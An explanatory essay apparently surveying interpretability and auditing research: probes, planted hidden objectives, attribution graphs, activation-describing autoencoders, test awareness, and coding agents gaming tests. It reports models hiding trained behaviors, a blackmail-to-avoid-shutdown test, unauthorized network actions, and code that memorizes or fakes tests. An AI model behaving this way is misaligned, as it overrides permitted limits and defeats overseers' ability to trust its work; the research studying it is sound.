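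An ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar requests than probes that used sparse autoencoder features, although the researchers had expected the reverse. Their reasoning was that an ordinary probe can use every number in an activation and may pick up accidental patterns, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the ordinary probe scored the harmful one higher at least 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe also did worse when it received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

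The features did help with cleaning the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such accidental differences also improved the data for the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to find similar problems in datasets. They write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that probes built on sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat other probes under difficult conditions, a substantially more negative result than they had reported a few months earlier.

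The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and other disappointing results. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tests the wrong thing, because a classifier limited to a few features might not generalize better even if the autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable ones. He thinks the result counts as much against interpretability in general as against sparse autoencoders, and that there was little reason to expect interpretability to help in this setting. He sees more promise in cases where nobody has data that isolates the problem, such as a classifier that relies on a person's gender when it shouldn't. His group had removed this influence by switching off the relevant features, without any examples labeled by gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than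 he had thought.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. I find this persuasive about usefulness, but it doesn't refute Marks's point about the cause.

*Position* (2025) offers another defense of sparse autoencoders, arguing that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers already know the concept they are interested in. In those tasks, they can collect examples and train a probe. Sparse autoencoders may still be valuable for discovering concepts that nobody has thought of.

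### Looking for a planted objective

An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective, but doesn't know what it is, has nothing specific to train a probe for. To study auditing, researchers deliberately train models, called model organisms, to have some unusual or undesirable behavior. Investigators who don't know the behavior then try to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues organized such a game with a model whose hidden objective was to please the automated systems that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found it. Sparse autoencoders, which require access to the model's activations, were among the successful techniques. But Marks says that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning and doesn't examine the model, was a good alternative in the same game. The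 game therefore shows that people can uncover a planted objective, but not that they have to look inside the model to do so. In another game, with models that deliberately underperform, questioning alone was not enough.

Human investigators can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent, which investigates 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect and presenting it as a complete solution. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose their behaviors. In each run, the agent makes ten guesses about one model, and the run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent does 16 runs with each combination of model and tool.

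The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The most effective additional tools didn't examine the model's internals either. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as beginnings of texts for the audited model to complete, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another tool that didn't examine internals made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and raised the rate to 53.2%. It exposed models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because these models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

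The benchmark includes five internal tools. One is a sparse autoencoder, and another is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to see which tokens that activation favors. A third is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two add a vector to the activations to make the model more honest or more willing to confess. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

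| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behavior | From examples of not confessing | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations showing the behavior | From examples of not confessing | Roughly unchanged at about 34% |
| Documents describing the behavior | From examples, with confessions as negative examples | −3.5 points |
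| Conversations showing the behavior | From examples, with confessions as negative examples | −3.8 points |

The four groups are equally large, so the gains and losses almost cancel. The honesty vector caused much of the loss. It made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with it. Without it, the other four tools would have added about three points on average.

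The tools helped in individual cases. For one model that is skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found the behavior in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two tools that only write prompts.

A tool can have a low success rate even when it finds relevant evidence, because the agent using it may not follow that evidence up. For the model that writes code to fit the tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of what the tools find. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

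### When the model doesn't explain itself

Tools that examine a model's internals should be most useful when the model's own account of its behavior is missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of those pieces. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

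| Information in addition to ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its explanation works best when that explanation is correct. When it is wrong, relevance patching helps by about four or five points. This method estimates how much each piece of information contributed to the decision by using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. The other internal tools don't reliably help.

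Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method's scores depended on whether a piece of information belonged to the hidden rule. This accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but at most 2.3% for the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. Much of the variation in several of these scores reflected which piece of information was being scored. A tool can thus correctly detect that the model represents a car's color without showing whether the color affects the decision. An AI research agent ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to improve the methods, but gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

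### How much depends on the planting

These results show whether a tool can recover a fact that researchers planted in a particular way, but a model that learns an unwanted behavior during ordinary training may store it in a different form.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used different methods to plant the same three harmless behaviors in models, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the models in each family showed the behavior about equally often, but how easily a tool found it still varied widely. The behavior was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the developers' original training data, which is closer to how a behavior might arise by accident.

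The researchers also trained fresh models, called students, on the ordinary answers of teacher models with a planted behavior. Activation oracles identified the behavior in 16.3% of cases in the students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly to have it. For students whose teachers had learned by comparing better and worse answers, the figure was 5.6%. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results. All the models were small, with about a billion weights, and nobody knows which training method most resembles the way such behaviors arise naturally.

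Planting a behavior can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training for a single behavior often damages the rest of the model. They examined Pando models that had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation and whose reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. They then retrained 80 of these models by a less damaging method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most of their general abilities, so its poor result in Pando may be partly due to the damage from training.

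The alternative is to study behavior that nobody planted. The right explanation isn't known, but researchers can change the prompt and measure what happens. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that does this for odd responses to real users' prompts. For example, a piece of code contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns a number from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2. Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

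The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the behavior. The agent could read the conversation and, in some runs, also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions, although all had helped in earlier auditing games. The result was the same when the agent used models from three different families. The researchers also had a stake in the tools, as Karvonen led the work on activation oracles.

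The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching because an agent that can change the model's activations could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their test also gives the agent a specific behavior to examine, so it doesn't measure whether the tools could alert an auditor to a behavior nobody had noticed.

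## Inspecting the models that companies deploy

When a company examines a model that it plans to sell, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so researchers have to check a tool's findings against other tools, experiments on the model, or the model's training data. Anthropic has done this with three tools on its Claude models. Attribution graphs trace how a model arrives at one token, the Jacobian lens lists words that an activation tends to make the model say, and natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences. Claude's weights are secret, so outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments, but anyone can try the lens and the autoencoders on open-weight models.

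### Tracing one answer through the network

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active but not how they influence each other. To trace that influence, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a model's feed-forward blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later one. If $a_i$ is the activation of feature *i* and $d_i^{\ell}$ is its direction for layer ℓ, the imitation of that layer's output is

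$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{i\ \text{at layer}\ \le\, \ell} a_i\, d_i^{\ell}$$

Training brings this sum close to the real output while keeping most features inactive. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features.

Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model, which people can read more easily than the original but which is much less accurate. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. (The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.)

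To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms. If a number in a block's output is 5 and the features add up to 4.2, the error term supplies the missing 0.8. They also copy the attention shares and the normalization factors from the original model's run. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the original output for this prompt, but it would do so even if its features were meaningless, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Error terms are unexplained, and the trace stops wherever it reaches one. Because the attention shares are copied, the graph shows what information an attention head moves but not why the head attends where it does.

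With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature *t* is a plain sum over earlier features and other sources:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Each term is one arrow in the attribution graph. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning keeps the features and arrows that contribute most to the output, directly or through other features. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, while the share of the behavior that the graph explains falls by 20%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand and label the groups.

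The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing that model's activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized "Austin" as the continuation, replacing the Texas features would not have had this effect.

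Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of the model's behavior for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, the model estimates the size of the answer and computes its last digit in parallel. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for sums near 92. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate one for sums ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit determine the sum, because 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

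Between the inputs and the sum, the graph contains features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues show why some such step is necessary. A feature's input *f* is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature is active whenever *f* is positive, and it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The values of *f* for these two sums have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter must also be positive. The feature therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, so no feature can detect an exact sum in a single step.

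Experiments on the original model mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit addition. In one list of academic references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature for arithmetic in general, not just in one prompt.

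When a user asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features for estimates and last digits as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers right, so its explanations don't have to match its calculations. Such a false account need not involve deception, but it will still mislead a user who relies on it to check the model's reasoning.

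### Reading concepts in the middle layers

The logit lens often gives unreadable results far from the output, because it applies the output table to earlier activations directly and a model doesn't represent information in the same way in every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which first converts the activation to the form used in the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in layer ℓ changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over a thousand prompts, over positions *t* in the text, and over all positions *t′* from *t* onward:

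$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation *h*, it computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output table and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens.

Averaging over many texts separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in one prompt. In the sentence about Dallas, strengthening the representation of Texas makes the model more likely to output "Austin", so derivatives from that prompt alone would associate the activation with Austin. Across many texts about Texas, the same change should mostly make the word "Texas" more likely. Including later positions also lets the lens detect concepts that might appear later in the model's output but not in its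 next word.

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words that occurred in neither the prompt nor the answer. As the model counted to five, "halfway" and then "done" appeared. The lens also showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading. In safety tests, the words included "leverage", "panic", "fake" and "fictional". Removing the representations of being in a test sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not, so these representations affected its behavior. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

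The lens's readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic lens also reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it misses most of a model's features. When researchers suppressed the representations that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens therefore shows an important part of the computation but misses much of the automatic processing.

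In an October update, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved the average. The original lens gave every position in a text equal weight, including those that produce very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these tables using learned weights. In practice, this mostly discards clusters that give poor readings. The new lens also computes the derivatives differently and filters out spurious words. It still has one table per layer, so it can directly replace the old lens. In their preliminary tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

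### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. If "Russian" and "user" both rank highly, the model may represent the user as Russian, or the user may have asked about Russia. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models to produce full descriptions. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor *R*, which has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error

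$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\ \|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between its output and the original activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

At first the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore start by training both models on short texts that they had Claude Opus 4.5 write about what a language model might be tracking at a given point in a passage. This brings the explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training the two models together then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

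A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the description is true, because the two models only have to share a code. If the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every activation that represents a rabbit, and the reconstructor turned "mouse" back into the rabbit activation, the error would be zero but the description would always be wrong. Starting from ordinary English and penalizing drift too far from that starting point make such a code less likely. The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French before reconstruction. Accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

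False details are a more common problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such an error may barely affect the reconstruction, since the wrong chronicle still conveys the right subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the descriptions with the original texts and found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

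All these checks compare claims about the text with the text itself, so they can't verify a claim such as "the model suspects a test." The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.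 This is the most convincing of the case studies, because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

In another case, the model had to use a tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive, but the descriptions alone can't establish which it was doing.

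The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behavior. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This supports the accuracy of the description, but the behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

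The most important finding for safety testing is how often the model appeared to recognize tests. A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves better because it recognizes the test. For each response, the researchers picked 50 random tokens and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Noqta (2026) reports rates of about 16% for tests involving destructive code and 26% for a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% for real conversations. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work also counted as test-aware, but both were about designing evaluations.

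Nobody can observe what the model represents about its situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. Strengthening an internal representation of being tested raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and weakening it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic gave equal or lower rates in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences could be noise.

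The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strong the model's test awareness is. They also depend on the number of tokens sampled from each response. With 50 random tokens, if one description in 1,000 mentioned an evaluation by mistake, these errors alone would make about 5% of responses count as test-aware. If real awareness showed up at only 1% of a response's tokens, the sample would miss it about 60% of the time.

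### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the autoencoders on the model from Marks's auditing game. Its creators had trained it on invented research about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the automated systems that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out that the model's odd habits came from its knowledge of reward model biases.

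According to Noqta, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines. In a typical success, the agent got the model to recommend chocolate, and the autoencoder's descriptions labeled this as a known reward model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not their common cause.

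The autoencoder was not trained on the invented research, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained that knowledge. An auditor of a commercial model could also start from a copy if the company grants access to the weights. The choice of layer also mattered, because an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. Agents that could search only the pretraining texts did well without it, because they found the invented research almost immediately.

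Success in this game doesn't mean a tool will help with every task, since a natural language autoencoder did not help the agent in Karvonen and colleagues' prediction test.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

These tools can show that something is present in a model, but they cannot show that nothing else is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective. A tool finds such objectives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to

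$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.85}{0.1 \times 0.85 + 0.9} \approx 8.6\%$$

If further runs were independent, 20 runs without a finding would reduce the chance of a missed objective to less than half a percent. But they all use the same tool on the same model, so repeating them wouldn't reveal an objective that the tool can't detect.

One such blind spot appeared in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The autoencoder detected test awareness less often than the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. This is partly because the suspicion takes up only a few tokens of a very long response, but the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor, even when other methods can detect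 it.

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors can therefore examine only parts of the long transcripts that AI agents produce. Attribution graphs don't explain the computation in their error terms or anything that pruning removes. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important computation, and that failing to find a problem should only very modestly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

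### From complete understanding to monitoring

A developer can act on a single finding even if the tool misses others, as Anthropic did when the descriptions led it to the faulty translations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to decompose models into understandable parts and work out how those parts interact.

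One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of deception or other problems. The text was never a complete record. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer and invented an intermediate result to fit it. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing down the steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that examine activations while a model is being trained or used. Natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on every token in training, but probes and sparse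 autoencoders might be feasible.

The team also investigates incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had reached the internet because the test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorized actions there. Anthropic blames failures in its operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Looking for the causes of a known action is easier than searching a model for every possible problem, because the investigator has a specific event to start from.

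Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that their team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. They measure progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for a real safety goal. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example, where adding a vector to the activations worked better than complex methods.

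### The case for aiming at complete understanding

Nanda's argument rests partly on disappointment with the original goal of fully understanding a model. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that this goal "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy details to give robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin writes in his introduction to the interview that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field "is probably dead".

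Supporters of fundamental research object to judging it by foreseeable benefits. One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that almost no one can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed their theories. A researcher who considers only plans that should work within ten years would miss such ideas. This is a good reason to fund some research without an immediate application, but it doesn't show that reverse-engineering language models will lead to such a breakthrough.

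*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the proxy tasks themselves. It argues that research on a model's internals has to compete with black-box methods that take less effort, so the work that survives is the work that beats those methods on the chosen measure, which may not improve anyone's understanding. The paper cites natural language autoencoders as a tool that achieves neither goal, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbalizer can invent the reasoning it is supposed to reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. But the faulty translations show that an unreliable description can still lead to a cause that people can verify independently, so the tool is useful for forming hypotheses, even if its descriptions are weak evidence for them.

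Lindsey and colleagues drew a further argument for open-ended exploration from their 2025 work with attribution graphs. They expected that finding the right hypothesis about a mechanism would often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable.

Researchers are still trying to understand models completely. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on this, and lists Olah, Sharkey and Gao among them. Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models reason and generalize, alongside its monitoring and investigations.

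## Judging generated code by tests and by the model's internal signals

Most people who get a program from a language model have no proof that it is correct and no access to the model's activations, so they test it on inputs for which they know the right output. Tests catch many faults, but they are weaker evidence when the program was written by a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands. An agent can revise its program until the tests pass, and passing them is sometimes easier than writing a program that does what the user asked for.

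### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with the judgment of human reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed 15 code changes that agents had made in real software projects. It estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each change so that the project would accept it. For changes that passed all the human-written tests, the estimated average was still 26 minutes, and the minimum was 15. The agents were from early 2025, so the times are out of date. But the tests covered only the core function, and project maintainers have other requirements too.

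*SpecBench*, a benchmark from 2026, measures how well programs written by coding agents do on tests the agents never saw. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might select rows, join tables and group results separately, while a hidden test needs all three in one query. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was larger for smaller models, and it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points for each doubling.

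The benchmark treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (2025) defines as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. Some of the gap is probably ordinary error. An agent that tries to implement every feature correctly but overlooks how two of them interact will fail the same hidden tests. Another agent, by contrast, wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized test inputs. Better tests of feature combinations would help the first agent correct its program, but the second might memorize those tests too.

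An agent can also pass tests by finding an existing solution. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved 87.1% of the tasks, but in 63% of these successes it had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%. Fixes that Opus derived itself made up only about 32 points of its original score, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% under the same restrictions. A copied fix may be good code, but the unrestricted scores overstate how often the agents would repair a bug that nobody has fixed before.

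Functional tests are even weaker evidence of security, because they use a program as its designers intended and an attacker doesn't. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities in real software. They counted a repair as successful if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the application's behavior. They had expected the models to fail or introduce a new vulnerability more than 30% of the time, and the results were worse. Some patches added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the cause of the vulnerability in place.

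The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, chose complex cases and varied how accurate and complete the information in the prompts was. Their overall failure rate therefore doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary requests, or when given accurate and complete information. The bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues proved don't give a rate for ordinary requests either, because some of their prompts were designed to elicit insecure code.

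### The database that stored nothing

A key-value store is a simple database in which `put(k, v)` saves the value *v* under the key *k* and `get(k)` returns it. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent had made such a store about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests, but it no longer stored data. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value when the benchmark requested it.

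Suppose the benchmark always saves the value 7*k* under the key *k*. The following program then passes:

```
def put(key, value):
    pass

def get(key):
    return 7 * key
```

The program is fast because `put` does nothing. A user who saves 555 under the key 3 gets back 21. This violates a short requirement: after `put(k, v)`, `get(k)` returns *v* until somebody saves another value under *k*. One test with an unpredictable value would have revealed the fault.

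Stoica and his colleagues discuss the general problem in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026). They distinguish three gaps:

- The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down.
- The model gap is the difference between the conditions that an evaluation assumes and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a description of the program's environment, not a language model.)
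- An evaluation gap exists when the evaluation accepts a program that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

Lorica finds the first two in the database case. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever users supply, and real users may store values that no formula can reconstruct. Closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other. If the developers had written down the requirement but kept the benchmark, the shortcut would still have passed. If they had switched to random values without stating everything they wanted, the agent might have kept the data only in memory, where a crash would erase it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* uses this omission as an example of an incomplete requirement.

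The case is an anecdote from a talk, so it shows that an agent can do this but not how often agents do. Asking for a proof that the code meets the short requirement would have ruled out this program, since a key of 3 and a value of 555 are a counterexample. A program with such a proof could still lose the data in a crash.

### Searching code for logic bugs

A logic bug violates an invariant, which is a rule the software is supposed to follow, such as "`get` returns what `put` saved". Automated bug-finding tools usually look for crashes or memory errors, and a `get` that returns 21 after `put` saved 555 causes neither. To find a logic bug, a tool needs the invariant, which often appears nowhere in the code.

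Language models can guess many of these rules from names, comments and documentation. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that uses this ability to propose a general property of a function and write a test for it. A tool called Hypothesis then generates many inputs to search for one that violates the property. If it finds one, the agent considers whether the code or the property is wrong.

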